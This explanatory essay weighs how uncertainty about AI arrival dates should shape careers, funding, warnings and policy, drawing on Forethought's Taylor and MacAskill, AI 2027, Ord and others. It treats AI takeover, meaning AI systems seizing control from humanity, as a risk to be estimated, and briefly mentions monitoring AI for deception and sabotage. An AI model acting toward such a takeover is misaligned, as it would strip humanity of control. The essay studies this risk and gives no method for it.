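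tlevin, who doubts his own multipliers, thinks the arguments for larger ratios are about as good as the arguments for smaller ones. But his figure of three could be more than twice too high and the job would still win. The student has more reason to check the other inputs. If the degree doubled her yearly impact, the options would tie even with threefold leverage. If she could do half of her policy work while studying, the break-even multiplier would rise from 1.2 to 2.4.

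So a distribution of dates doesn't always favour slow plans. It first strengthened the case for the degree because it included futures in which the student would have longer to use it. But it also included the years before 2029, and once tlevin gave those years extra weight, the case against the degree was stronger. He notes that a degree is one of the more flexible long-term investments, since it is still useful if AI hasn't arrived by 2029. He thinks research aimed at a distant arrival is a worse investment because it is harder to target.

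### Choosing a convenient date, or waiting for certainty

Ord warns policymakers against two other ways of mishandling a wide range of dates. Some who hear that experts can't rule out either an early or a late arrival will feel free to believe whichever they prefer. He compares this to a mayor who hears that the volcano beside her town has a 20% chance of erupting next year, and who carries on as if it won't erupt, since the experts find that credible too. If evacuating is a tenth as bad as being caught by an eruption, a 20% chance is twice what she needs to justify evacuating. Someone who wants to believe AI will arrive early can misuse the uncertainty in the same way, by pointing out that nobody has shown 2028 to be impossible.

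The other mistake is to wait until the uncertainty goes away. Ord expects it to last until AI is almost here, when it will be too late for anything but knee-jerk responses. Waiting does sometimes bring useful evidence. Between August and November 2026, Lifland and his colleagues learned that they might have about one year left instead of about four. But anyone who had put off preparing until the forecasts were clearer would then have needed the time they had spent waiting.

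It is better to start now with something that can be changed, and to decide in advance when to review it. Mowshowitz similarly thinks a plan is bad if it needs the crucial events in AI to happen after 2027, and also bad if it needs them to happen in 2027 and has no fallback.

### "Consider chilling out in 2028"

Review dates can also go wrong if people choose them by looking at a single year. In June 2025 Valentine, a long-standing member of the online forum LessWrong, proposed a review date in *Consider chilling out in 2028*. He suggested that if the situation in January 2028 felt basically the same as it did when he was writing, people worried about AI should pause and seriously reconsider their focus on doom. He compared this to a stop-loss order, which automatically sells an investment if its price falls too far.

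Valentine accepted that AI poses a real danger, but suspected that some of the fear came from people's own emotional distress. He argued that the community had spent about two decades trying to frighten people into action, which had led to exhaustion, burnout and sometimes bad behaviour. He expected people in 2028 to say that timelines had turned out a little longer than they thought but that AGI was still just around the corner. A friend of his likened this to a Shepard tone, a sound that seems to rise in pitch forever but is really a loop.

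Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that 2028 was a poor test. He said most people he knew with fairly short timelines thought 2032–2037 was the most likely period and did not expect anything terrible by 2028, so an uneventful 2028 would not be evidence against their views. He estimated that the proposal made no sense under about 80% of the predictions people had registered. Another commenter observed that for such people, working as hard as possible until 2028 and then relaxing was exactly the opposite of what made sense. Valentine answered that he hadn't known this, because almost everyone he heard from was worried about the next few years.

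A reasonable forecaster's dates should also move a little later as time passes without AI arriving. Suppose someone held the Kokotajlo forecast that Ord described, and reached January 2029 without any such AI and without learning anything else. She would remove the 28% for the term just ended and rescale the rest to total 100%. Her probability for the next four years would be 35/72, or 49%, and her median would move from 2030 to early 2033. As Valentine predicted, she would say that timelines were a bit longer than she had thought and that AI was still quite likely to come soon, but explaining this would not require an emotional loop.

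His complaint was still fair, because people who can always move the date should be able to name something that would change their minds. Habryka suggested watching for when AI companies can no longer scale up just by spending more and have to wait for global chip production to grow, which might slow progress markedly. Someone who expects AI in the 2030s can check for that well before the decade ends.

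The forecasts of November 2026 make January 2028 a better test for some people than it was when Valentine wrote. Suppose one forecaster gives a 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually everything before 2028, and a sceptic gives 10%. If it doesn't happen, the sceptic will have given that outcome 90% and the forecaster 35%, so the evidence will favour the sceptic by about 2.6 to 1. If the forecaster had instead given a 35% chance, the ratio would be only about 1.4 to 1. If governments or companies deliberately slow AI down before then, the lack of such AI by 2028 will be much weaker evidence about who was right.

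### When a single date is useful

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the best-known dated scenario, describes the arrival of superhuman AI almost month by month. Kokotajlo and colleagues found that claims about the future were often frustratingly vague, so they tried to be as concrete and quantitative as they could, although this meant describing only one of many possible futures. They invited readers to argue with the scenario and planned to offer thousands of dollars in prizes for the best alternatives. At the time of publication, they considered 2027 the most likely year, but their median estimates were somewhat later.

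Lifland, a co-author, says in *50* (2026), an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, that vague claims are more likely to be true, but he thinks it is valuable to work through specific hypotheses in detail even when each one is unlikely. If a story has five independent details, each with an 80% chance of being right, the chance that all five are right is only about 33%. A reader can still learn from the story which decisions would come up, who would have to make them and what those people would need to know.

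Detail also makes mistakes easier to find. The scenario put the leading AI company's revenue at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026, and Todd could check that against Anthropic's actual rate of around $65 billion. He also reported that events overall had moved 70–90% as fast as in the story. Nobody can check a distribution that runs from 2027 to after 2050 this way, at least not for decades. A date alone is not enough either. Lee points out that no one will be able to score "AGI 2027" fairly at the end of 2027, because the report never defined AGI.

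Using a single date does no harm in some decisions. If the same plan is best whether AI arrives in 2028, 2035 or 2050, a planner can ignore the distribution. If a project's value rises by the same amount with each extra year before AI arrives, she can get the right answer from the average date. She can't substitute the median, which in distributions like Kokotajlo's is much earlier than the average. A team may also need a shared deadline to coordinate its work, and members with different forecasts can agree to finish by the end of 2027 without agreeing that AI will arrive then.

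A harder case is someone who now believes the November forecasts. In the example with the five plans, the specialised plan for a period beats the flexible one when that period has more than half the weight. If Lifland and his colleagues applied this to the time before 2028, those at 65% would choose the specialised plan on probability alone. Those at 35% would choose it only if their leverage were nearly twice as high before 2028 as afterwards. Planning for a single early date could then be right for someone at either end of the range, though the person at 35% would have to establish her leverage first. Both would still want a plan for January 2028 in case the AI had not arrived.

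## Assuming that early arrival gives everyone the most influence

A person's leverage in a short world depends on their job, their goal and how soon "short" is. The mistake is to apply a leverage estimate made for one kind of person, goal or date to another. In the running example, a woman with fourfold leverage gave the short world 63% of the decision weight, while a colleague whose skills would count for only half as much there as in a long world gave it 18%. If he used her factor of four, he would also arrive at 63%, and he might choose a plan that suits her skills rather than his.

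Mia Taylor and William MacAskill tried to estimate some of these differences in Forethought's research note of January 2026. They compare three dates by which AI might fully automate AI research (the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045), leaving aside how likely each date is. In the 2027 case, one of today's leading American companies very probably gets there first, in a world much like the present one, and AI then improves very fast. By 2035, China may have taken the lead, and governments and businesses will have had a decade to get used to AI at roughly today's level. By 2045, the United States and China are about equally likely to be ahead, and AI probably improves more slowly after automating the research.

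### Two kinds of impact

Taylor and MacAskill consider two ways of improving the long-term future. One is to reduce the risk of an AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from humanity. The other is to make the future better if no takeover happens, for example by preventing a small group from using AI to stage a coup. The value of each is a product of two terms:

takeover impact = reduction in takeover risk × value of the future without a takeover

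trajectory impact = increase in the value of the future without a takeover × chance of avoiding a takeover

The second term is there because solving one problem is worth little if the other goes unsolved. Preventing an AI takeover secures only the future that follows, which may be a dictatorship, and preventing a dictatorship achieves nothing if AI takes over anyway.

Most arguments for high leverage in short worlds concern only the first term of takeover impact, the amount of risk a person can remove. The greater danger in a short world reduces trajectory impact, because improvements to the future count only if a takeover is avoided. Suppose the chance of avoiding a takeover is 60% if AI comes early and 90% if it comes late, and that a project would raise the value of a future without a takeover by 0.01, on a scale where a takeover is 0 and the best achievable future is 1. The project is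 worth 0.006 in the short world and 0.009 in the long one. To do as much good in the short world, it would have to raise the value of that future by 0.015.

### The value of a future without a takeover

To compare takeover impact across the three dates, Taylor and MacAskill each estimated how good the future would be if nobody did anything further and no takeover happened. They assumed that nearly all the value lies in reaching a future close to the best possible, and that any of four failures within about a century would rule this out:

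- Fewer than 20 people end up controlling almost all the world's resources.
- Another catastrophe, such as a war or an engineered pandemic, causes extinction or lasting damage to civilisation.
- Too few of the people with power have values that would lead somewhere good even after careful reflection.
- People fix their values too early, adopt harmful ideas, or can't strike bargains with those whose values differ.

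The table gives each author's estimate of the chance that people avoid each failure, assuming they have avoided the ones above it. The last row is the product of these chances.

| | Taylor: 2027 | 2035 | 2045 | MacAskill: 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extreme concentration of power | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| No other catastrophe | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
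| Good enough values | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| No failure of reflection or bargaining | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
| Value of the future | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

Taylor explains roughly where her first row comes from. In the 2027 case, she gives the United States an 85% chance of a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate every other country, and China a 10% chance. She puts the risk of a coup at 22% if the United States has that lead, and the risk of extreme concentration at about 50% if China has it. The total risk is 0.85 × 0.22 + 0.10 × 0.50, or about 24%, which leaves 76%. For 2035, the American coup risk falls to 10% because society has had longer to prepare, but China's chance of the lead rises to 30%. These changes largely offset each other, so the result improves only to 80%.

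MacAskill is much more pessimistic than Taylor, mainly because he thinks good enough values are much less likely. But this difference hardly matters, because the comparison between 2027 and 2035 depends only on ratios. Taylor's estimate for 2035 is 1.29 times her estimate for 2027 (0.27 / 0.21), and MacAskill's is 1.54 times his (0.068 / 0.044). So if someone could cut takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 case, the 2027 case would have higher leverage only if they could cut the risk there by more than 1.29 points on Taylor's figures, or more than 1.54 points on MacAskill's.

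The choice also depends on how likely each case is. Someone who thinks the 2035 case is twice as likely as the 2027 case should favour 2027 only if she could remove at least 2.6 times as much risk in the 2027 case as in the 2035 case by Taylor's estimates, or 3.1 times as much by MacAskill's.

Taylor and MacAskill both give the 2045 case a lower value than the 2035 case. To have equal leverage in 2045, someone would need to remove 93% more risk than in 2035 by Taylor's estimates, or 58% more by MacAskill's. Taylor's figure appears to be slightly off, because her four probabilities for 2045 multiply to about 0.157, not 0.14. Correcting this would lower her threshold to about 75% without changing the order of her three cases.

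### How easily the ranking could change

These numbers are guesses, as the authors acknowledge. They first expected the future to be more valuable in longer timelines, because short ones seemed so chaotic. They changed their minds partly when they saw how much China's growing chances mattered. They warn that a slightly different model, or "creating these estimates on a different day", could easily make the shortest timeline look most valuable.

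A small change in Taylor's estimates would reverse the ranking. If she had put the last two probabilities for 2027 at 66% and 57%, instead of 57% and 50%, the 2027 case would have come out just ahead of 2035. She calls both probabilities "illegible guesses", and MacAskill says he is especially unsure of his figures for reflection and bargaining. They consider the method more important than the ranking. People should ask what a future without a takeover would be worth, as well as how much risk they can remove.

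One reader of the note asked why we should expect the United States to lose its lead just because AI takes longer, and complained that such an important premise was barely explained. Taylor and MacAskill argue that Chinese companies would have time to overtake, that China might learn to make advanced chips itself, and that it may be better at expanding industrial production quickly. If Taylor had kept each country's chance of a decisive lead at its 2027 level and changed only the American coup risk, her estimated chance of avoiding extreme concentration would have *risen* to 89% by 2045. Someone who rejects the premise should therefore expect longer timelines to look better than they do in the table.

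### Workers, funders and different goals

Even with the same estimates of the future's value, different people should focus on different dates. Taylor and MacAskill reach these conclusions:

| Work | Where leverage is probably highest |
|---|---|
| Reducing takeover risk, by experienced people who can start now | Nearer 2027 |
| Funding work to reduce takeover risk | Nearer 2035 |
| Improving a future without a takeover | Later still, perhaps 2045 |

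Experienced researchers and policymakers can do useful work immediately, and in the 2027 case there would be little time to train anyone else. Forethought finds it plausible that such people can remove enough extra risk to pass the 29% and 54% thresholds.

Funders are in a different position because money is harder to use quickly. Taylor and MacAskill doubt that anyone could find good uses for tens of billions of dollars before the end of 2027. With more time, funders could build up organisations gradually. If AI also improved more slowly at the end, they might have a long period when they could pay for as many human-level AI workers under human control as they wanted, without having to recruit or train them.

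Funders can also save their money, while a researcher can't save this year's working hours for 2035. If a funder's money grows by 10% a year, each dollar saved in 2027 becomes about $2.14 by 2035. On Taylor's figures, a dollar spent by 2027 would have to remove 2.14 × 1.29, or about 2.8 times as much risk as a dollar spent in 2035. A researcher's threshold is only 1.29 because she has nothing to invest, although she could use the time to improve her skills.

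The argument about tens of billions applies less to small donors. Someone with $20,000 to give may know of a good team that will run out of money in March, and she doesn't need to worry whether the field could absorb a thousand times as much. She should still ask what her savings might achieve later, but she shouldn't assume that she has a large foundation's leverage.

People trying to improve a future without a takeover have a reason to focus on longer timelines, in which society is more likely to survive until their work matters. Taylor and MacAskill expect more years of safety research, and slower progress at the end, to lower the risk of takeover. They acknowledge that today's AI may be unusually safe because it learns from human writing, and that a later kind might not be. They also can't tell whether people could improve the future more if advanced AI arrived later. Researchers would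 understand the problems better by then, but the AI safety community would probably have less influence over the developers. It has close links with today's leading companies, and would find it harder to reach decision-makers in a government project or in China. Taylor and MacAskill's recommendation of 2045 is therefore tentative.

Influence also depends on seniority. Delaney thinks people at leading AI companies and in key government jobs should focus more on very short timelines, and high-school students on longer ones, even if they all agree about when AI will arrive. Many people who work on AI safety are still junior and will have more influence in ten years. A 17-year-old who copies a senior official's plan is acting as if she already had influence that she may only gain later.

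tlevin's calculation about the master's degree is a harder case. The threefold multiplier for work before 2029 came from an internal survey at a grant-maker, and Multiplier applied it to someone considering an entry-level policy job. The survey also dates from 2024, when the end of 2028 was more than four years away, and a student choosing late in 2026 has only about two. But tlevin was open about how rough the multiplier was, and a much smaller one would still have favoured the job. It is reasonable to borrow a number in this way if the borrower says so and checks how wrong it could be before the decision changes.

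### What "short" used to mean

Leverage estimates can also go out of date because people keep using "short" for earlier and earlier arrivals. Helen Toner (2025), an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, described the change in *"Long" timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short*. Before ChatGPT appeared in 2022, people with short timelines argued that extremely advanced AI might arrive within their lifetimes, perhaps within 10 or 20 years. They wanted to start preparing at once, because work such as safety research and international agreements could take years or decades. Their opponents saw no evidence that AI would become very advanced in the next 30 years or so, and thought preparing for it would be a waste of time.

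Toner mentions a 2016 post that took 8,500 words to argue that the chance of advanced AI by 2036 was more than 10%. Today, 2036 counts as a long timeline. *Broad timelines* says that people with short timelines now often expect AI within five years, while many with long timelines expect human-level AI in 10 or 20. According to Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*, the debate ten years ago was over whether AGI was more than a century away or might be as close as 20 years. Even people who doubt that AI threatens human survival now often say AGI is five or ten years away, and some say it is already here.

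A reader of Toner's essay objected that this change has happened only in technology circles. When someone recently asked a room of computational physicists whether AI might soon take their jobs, they laughed and answered "not in our lifetimes". For that audience "short" may still mean 20 years, so they could easily misunderstand advice from someone who means two years.

The change matters because different work is useful with 15 years to go than with two. Suppose a woman can spend the next two years either doing research or training two students, who will then do research until AI arrives. The field will do 1,500 researcher-years of other work if AI is 15 years away, but only 150 if it is two years away. With the diminishing returns that Cotton-Barratt assumed, her impact is roughly proportional to the share she adds to the total.

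| Her choice | AI in 15 years | AI in 2 years |
|---|---|---|
| Research | 2 / 1,500 = 0.13% | 2 / 150 = 1.3% |
| Training students | 26 / 1,500 = 1.7% | 0 |

A person's leverage when AI is two years away is ten times as high if she does research, but falls from 1.7% to nothing if she trains students. Someone who decided in 2015 that teaching was the best preparation for short timelines could have been right, but that conclusion depended on having about 15 years. She would be wrong to keep it when only two years are left, even though people call both timelines "short".

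Toby Ord's examples of slow work that paid off would have achieved little in two years. In 2009, he and MacAskill started Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity. Seventeen years later, more than 10,000 people had joined. When Ord met Allan Dafoe about ten years ago, Dafoe was trying to found a field called AI governance, which now has hundreds of practitioners.

Cotton-Barratt's estimates have the same limitation. His "soon" scenario ran from 2015 to 2035, so it includes both the 2027 case and the 2035 case in Forethought's comparison. In his first model, work on early AI was about three times as valuable as work on AI that arrived after 2035, but that result can't be used to choose between preparing for 2027 and preparing for 2035. Forethought's conclusions will also go out of date. In January 2026 the end of 2027 was almost two years away. By November there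 was little more than a year left, so someone who could have finished a useful project by starting in January may not have time now.

### Most skilled workers may still have more leverage in short worlds

None of this shows that the usual advice is wrong for the people who most often hear it. Ryan Greenblatt claimed that *most* people should focus on short timelines, and added that he might mean most of the labour supply weighted by quality. His claim is more about skilled workers than about funders or schoolchildren, and Forethought largely agrees with him about experienced people who work on takeover risk.

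The thresholds are also fairly low. Suppose the fourfold leverage in the running example measured only how much takeover risk the woman could remove, with 2027 as her short world and 2035 as her long one. The future is worth less in the short world, and adjusting for this reduces her factor of four to 3.1 on Taylor's figures and 2.6 on MacAskill's. With her credence of 0.3, the short world still gets 57% or 53% of the decision weight, so she doesn't have to change her mind.

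Delaney lists the note among earlier work on the question and also leans towards shorter timelines, though only slightly. He suggests planning around the 30th percentile of one's distribution, which would be early 2029 for someone with the Kokotajlo forecast that Ord used.

A reader who replied to Delaney argued for going further. If AI arrives late, people can do most of the work to prepare for it later, but if it arrives early, they have to do that work now. This is a good reason to postpone many projects, but Forethought points out that some can't wait. A candidate for state office who gets help in 2026 could hold an influential national office by 2035, and an AI safety community in China would probably take many years to build. For someone whose best opportunity is a project like these, starting later would lose much of the benefit.

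The answer can also depend on how dangerous a person thinks AI is. Greenblatt expects most kinds of work to achieve more in riskier worlds. But Delaney notes that very pessimistic people may conclude the opposite, because they think success is realistic only if AI comes late. He refers to a model in which the chance of success follows an S-shaped (logistic) curve as effort increases. A little extra effort then changes that chance in proportion to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the risk of disaster, so it does the most good when the risk is 50% and very little when disaster is almost certain or almost impossible.

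| Risk in the short world | Risk in the long world | Effect of the same push, short to long |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5% | 3.4 times as large |
| 95% | 50% | About a fifth as large |

Two researchers with the same skills and timelines could therefore disagree about which world gives them more influence. Benson-Tilsen is pessimistic about an early arrival, which puts him close to the second row.

Greenblatt is most sympathetic to the counterargument that many people should plan for longer timelines because a large share of people's work should go towards improving futures without a takeover, and that work has more leverage when AI comes late. He currently rejects both premises but is very uncertain about them. Taylor and MacAskill tentatively accept the premise about leverage, and their arithmetic gives some support to the other. If the chance of avoiding a takeover is 80% and the future after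 that would be worth only 0.2, raising its value by 0.01 adds 0.008, while lowering takeover risk by one percentage point adds 0.002. The first gain is four times as large, though it may also be much harder to achieve. A skilled worker who could do either kind of work needs to compare what she could achieve in each before she assumes that her leverage is highest if AI comes early.

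## What warnings and policies cost if AI arrives late

The woman in the running example gives the short world a probability of 0.3, so she still thinks AI will probably arrive late. Anything she does to prepare for early AI may also have bad effects in the long world. A public warning may make her look foolish, or a law she campaigned for may hold back useful technology for years. She makes a mistake if she compares her options by how much good they would do in the short world without counting these bad effects.

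### How much harm reverses the choice

With fourfold leverage, an action aimed at the short world is worth 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 units, and one aimed at the long world is worth 0.7 × 1 = 0.7. This assumes that the first action has no effect if AI arrives late. If it does *H* units of harm in that case, it is worth 1.2 − 0.7*H*. The two actions are equally good when *H* is 0.5 / 0.7, or about 0.71. Above that, she should choose the action for the long world, and above about 1.71, even doing nothing would be better than the first action.

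So a fairly small harm is enough, only about 70% as large as the good she could have done in the long world, because she thinks the long world is more than twice as likely as the short one. The limit on the harm she can accept also falls quickly as her leverage falls. If she adjusts her factor of four for the value of the future, as Taylor and MacAskill suggest, the factor drops to 3.1 or 2.6, and the limit drops to 0.33 or 0.11 units.

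Transfer can raise the limit. Research on how to catch an AI system deceiving its users might still be useful in 2045, for instance. If half a unit of value survives in the long world, the short-world action is worth 1.2 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 1.55, and it can do up to 1.21 units of harm before the other action is better. But the other action may also be of some use if AI comes early, and this lowers the limit again. If *p* is her credence in the short world, *c* is what the short-world action achieves in the long world, and *b* is what the long-world action achieves in the short one, then:

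harm at which the actions are equal = p / (1 − p) × (4 − b) + c − 1

| Short-world action's value in the long world | Long-world action's value in the short world | Harm at which they are equal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.21 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.79 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.71 |

### How *AI 2027* got its year

*AI 2027* is a good test case because its title puts a date on a warning that millions of people could read about in the news. It began as a sequel to "What 2026 Looks Like", a 2021 blog post in which Kokotajlo promised a second part about 2027 and beyond. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says that someone reading the post four years later, without checking the date, could have taken it for a slightly garbled history. OpenAI hired Kokotajlo a year after he wrote the post. He later left and founded the AI Futures Project to produce the sequel.

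When the team started the first draft in January 2024, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027. According to the AI Futures Project, his median had moved to 2028 by February 2025, two months before publication, and Lifland's median at publication was 2031. Lifland told AXRP that moving the story by a year or two would have taken a lot of work. The whole team still considered 2027 one of the most likely years, so they kept that year.

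The response to AI 2027 was about as large as Lifland's 90th-percentile guess. Readers focused on the date more than the authors had expected, and Lifland thinks the title was one reason. Some fixated on 2027 exactly, and some were annoyed if it wasn't the authors' median forecast.

In January 2026 the AI Futures Project published a list of errors in news coverage of its latest forecasts. Articles in the *Guardian*, *Inc.* and the *Daily Mirror* had implied that the forecasters were once confident that advanced AI would arrive in 2027. Several outlets had also exaggerated the change in the forecasts by comparing the old most likely year, 2027, with a new median. Kokotajlo's median had moved by about two and a half years, from 2028 to the end of 2030, but counting from 2027 gives three and a half. Journalists also credited him with results that used Lifland's settings in the group's new model,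 although the settings were labelled as Lifland's on the website.

*Inc.* ran the headline "AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027—Now He's Changing His Timeline". In the scenario, superhuman AI arrives in 2027, but it kills almost everyone in only one of the two endings, and not until 2030. The authors had mentioned their uncertainty several times in the original text. In response to the coverage, they added a paragraph about this uncertainty to the foreword and made Kokotajlo's settings the default on the website.

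### Did the title cost too much credibility?

In *Broad timelines*, Ord predicts that some of the damage will come in 2027 itself. He warns that when a named year passes without incident, the public may write off the wider community as well as the people who named it. Yudkowsky (2025) was harsher in the comments on his post *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*. He said the 2027 title was "sacrificing credibility come 2027 on the altar of pretending to be a prophet", and that it gained short-term attention at the expense of "more cooperative actors".

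If he is right about those other people, the harm is easy to underestimate, because the person who names a year gets most of the attention while everyone who works on AI risk shares the loss. Suppose forty of them each lose 0.02 units of influence in the long world. The woman in the example might notice only her own 0.02, but the total of 0.8 is enough to reverse her choice.

One of the scenario's authors, who had argued for the title "What Superintelligence Looks Like", replied that the team had interviewed Yudkowsky early in the project and would probably have picked a different title if he had complained. Oliver Habryka defended the date because he thought people who believe timelines are that short should say so loudly, so that others take the problem seriously and they can stand corrected if they turn out to be wrong. Another commenter thought the exact year would hardly matter, since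 nobody would hold the title against the team if AI was obviously transforming the world by the end of 2027, and calling the scenario "AI 2029" wouldn't protect them from criticism if it wasn't.

An earlier episode gives some support for this. In another discussion of Yudkowsky's post, MacAskill recalls that a couple of leading AI safety researchers began arguing for five-year timelines in 2017. They were much too early, but he now calls them "remarkably insightful" because they had expected AI to improve mainly through scale. People who knew their reasoning could judge it separately from the date. The public is less likely to do that with *AI 2027*, because many people have heard only the title, and newspapers were reporting a change of mind as a retreat a year before 2027 began.

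Yudkowsky doesn't think people should soften their warnings, either. In the post, he imagines someone on a sinking steamship calling passengers to the lifeboats, until a man in an expensive suit announces that by his expert analysis there is a 10% chance of the ship sinking as early as next week. A warning that sounds too cautious does its harm if timelines are short, because nobody then has time to correct it. Yudkowsky has also named dates himself, and a commenter reminded him that in 2017 he bet at even odds that AI would kill everyone by the start of 2030.

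The scenario could have appeared without a year in its title, so the fair comparison is with the same story under a plain title, not with silence. Suppose that, if timelines are short, the scenario would do three units of good under a plain title and four with the year. At a credence of 0.3 in short timelines, the year adds an expected 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 units, so it is worth including only if it would do less than 0.3 / 0.7, or about 0.43, units of harm if timelines are long. At a credence of 0.5, the limit is one unit. The scenario may still turn out to be right about 2027, in which case the year in its title will have done no harm.

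The rest of the scenario should keep much of its value if AI comes late. Lifland thinks it is bringing many people into AI safety with a clearer picture of the danger than they would otherwise have had, and they can use that picture in the 2030s. He was disappointed that others wrote so few good alternative scenarios in response.

### Evidence from tornado warnings

Better evidence about false alarms comes from weather forecasting. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), the economists Simmons and Sutter studied American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. The false-alarm ratio, which is the share of warnings not followed by a tornado, varies across the country. Simmons and Sutter used a regression model to test whether tornadoes harm more people where this ratio has been higher, with other factors held constant.

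In a study of US tornadoes from 1986 to 2004, Simmons and Sutter found that a false-alarm ratio (the share of warnings not followed by a tornado) one standard deviation higher raised expected deaths by 12–29% and expected injuries by 14–32%. The result held when they measured the ratio over different areas and periods. They estimate that the fall in the national ratio during those years reduced deaths by 4–11%.

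However, Simmons and Sutter thought the National Weather Service couldn't save lives by issuing warnings either more or less readily. Warning more readily catches more tornadoes but also raises more false alarms, and the casualty effects of false alarms and of longer warning times were about equal. Forecasters later raised their threshold for issuing warnings. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*, this made them more likely to miss tornadoes and left residents less time to take cover, but Simmons saw merit in having fewer false alarms.

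People also put up with many false alarms. About 75% of tornado warnings in the United States are false, according to *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019), a study based on four surveys of 4,162 people in the Southeast. If someone warned the public whenever the chance of transformative AI in the next few years reached 25%, about three in four of her warnings would come to nothing even if all her probabilities were right. She would still be right to give them if preparing took little enough time and money.

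The comparison suggests that a missed date would reduce trust without destroying it, but the percentages don't transfer to warnings about AI. Residents hear many tornado warnings from one official source and find out within hours whether each was right. Warnings about AI come from people who disagree with one another, and the public may judge them all by the most famous one. A forecast about AI can also miss its date and still be partly right. If AI in December 2027 is doing most of the work of AI research but isn't yet superhuman, few people will feel that *AI 2027* was a false alarm. And sheltering from a tornado takes an hour, whereas a government that acts on a warning about AI may pass laws that last for decades.

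### Policies that pay off only if AI comes early

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, worried about such laws in *Import AI 405*, an issue of his newsletter from March 2025. He believed that powerful AI would probably arrive during the current presidential term and wanted to be more open about it, but he was uneasy about recommending policies that made sense only if he was right. Until then, he had recommended four things that he thought would help whether powerful AI arrived in 2030, 2035 or 2040:

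- independent organisations that measure and test AI systems
- closer government monitoring of AI's effects on the economy
- investment in chip manufacturing and electricity generation
- better security at the leading AI companies

Clark thought these measures would almost certainly be too weak if powerful AI arrived in late 2026 or 2027. He gave three examples of stronger measures that people might regret.

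| Measure | Benefit if AI comes early | Cost if AI comes late |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme security at AI companies | Less risk from hackers and insiders | Unpleasant work, slower progress, and companies that may abandon security because it is so onerous |
| Compulsory testing by third parties before release | Outside checks on dangerous systems | Friction in development and a political backlash |
| Publicising specific ways to misuse AI | Policymakers may pay attention | They may ignore later warnings if the misuse doesn't happen |

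The fight over SB 1047, an AI safety bill in California, gave Clark a recent example of the backlash against compulsory testing. Publicising a misuse has another drawback, whether AI arrives early or late, because it may give somebody the idea.

Clark calls the first four measures "no regret" actions, but even measures that are useful whether AI arrives early or late can have downsides. Chip factories and power stations are expensive, and they could also speed up AI, which someone worried about a takeover would count as a harm. Security is on both of his lists, so for some measures the question is how far to go. For example, a company can require hardware keys and background checks without making its researchers miserable.

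The harm a policy does also depends on how long it lasts. Suppose compulsory testing does 0.2 units of harm for each year it is unnecessary. If AI arrives late, a law that expires after three years would do 0.6 units, just under the limit of 0.71 for the woman in the example. A ten-year law would do two units, and she would be better off with no law. Legislators can renew a temporary law if AI is advancing quickly, though a hostile majority could let it lapse just as it was becoming useful.

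An expiry date on a law doesn't help if the law's effects outlast it. Ord's example in *Broad timelines* is American export controls on advanced chips. If transformative AI arrives in 2028, the controls may have denied China computing power when it mattered most. But they also give China a reason to build its own chip industry. By 2035 it would have had 13 years to get good at making chips, and could be ahead of the United States. Ord says the White House considered this danger when it drafted the controls but was focused on shorter timelines.

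Repealing the controls in 2030 would not close Chinese factories. The size of this harm is uncertain, because China might have built many of them anyway. But suppose the controls would do three units of good if AI came early and one unit of harm if it came late. A government should then impose them only if it thinks early AI is more than 25% likely, since 0.25 × 3 equals 0.75 × 1. If the harm were as large as the good, the threshold would be 50%.

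People who agree about these harms can still disagree about a policy because they have different timelines. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, predicted in early 2025 that AI comparable to a country of geniuses could arrive by 2026 or 2027, and would arrive "almost certainly no later than 2030". If that means a 95% chance, then with fourfold leverage a short-world policy would have to do more than 75 units of harm in the long world before he should prefer the long-world policy. With the same leverage and Ord's one in five chance of AI within five years, the two policies are equally good, so any harm the short-world policy did in the long world would make the long-world policy better.

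Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares governments to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to say hello. He notes that in four years AI models have gone from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. This is a strong reason for governments to start work now, since slow institutions need a long head start, but a weaker reason to adopt measures that are hard to undo. A government that takes years to pass a law may take as long to repeal it, so if AI progress slows, people could be stuck with a mistake for a long time.

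A supporter of pausing frontier AI development could answer that a pause makes sense on any timeline if companies can't build the next system safely. This argument is strongest for a pause with clear conditions for ending it. Without such conditions, the harm from a pause depends heavily on timelines. If dangerous AI is twenty years away, a pause that starts now might delay medical and scientific benefits for two decades, and the public might lose patience with it before it is needed.

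### Which actions are harmless in a long world?

Ryan Greenblatt expects work aimed at short timelines to transfer well to long ones. He agreed that people doing such work should think about what might go wrong if AI came late, but said the harm was usually minor.

For research, he is probably right. Someone who spends 2027 learning how to monitor AI systems for sabotage may find that much of what she learned doesn't apply to the systems of 2040. But that does no damage, and with fourfold leverage and a credence of 0.3 in short timelines, her research is still the better choice, by 1.2 to 0.7. It doesn't need to transfer well as long as it does little harm. There are exceptions, such as safety research that also helps companies build more powerful AI, or a published study of how AI could help make a weapon. The argument also holds for independent testing and for security measures that employees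 can live with, which mostly take money and time.

Greenblatt was advising people on what to work on, and most of them don't write laws or make predictions. His claim is much less plausible for the few who do. A prediction whose main message is a date is of little use if AI arrives late, and the person who made it can't take it back. Ord thinks people who take long timelines seriously should be less willing to say things that would discredit them if AI arrived late, or to compromise their values to please the current leaders of companies and governments. An alliance with one administration might be the quickest way to get a policy adopted by 2028, but by 2035 there will have been at least one new president, who may remember which side the policy's advocates took.

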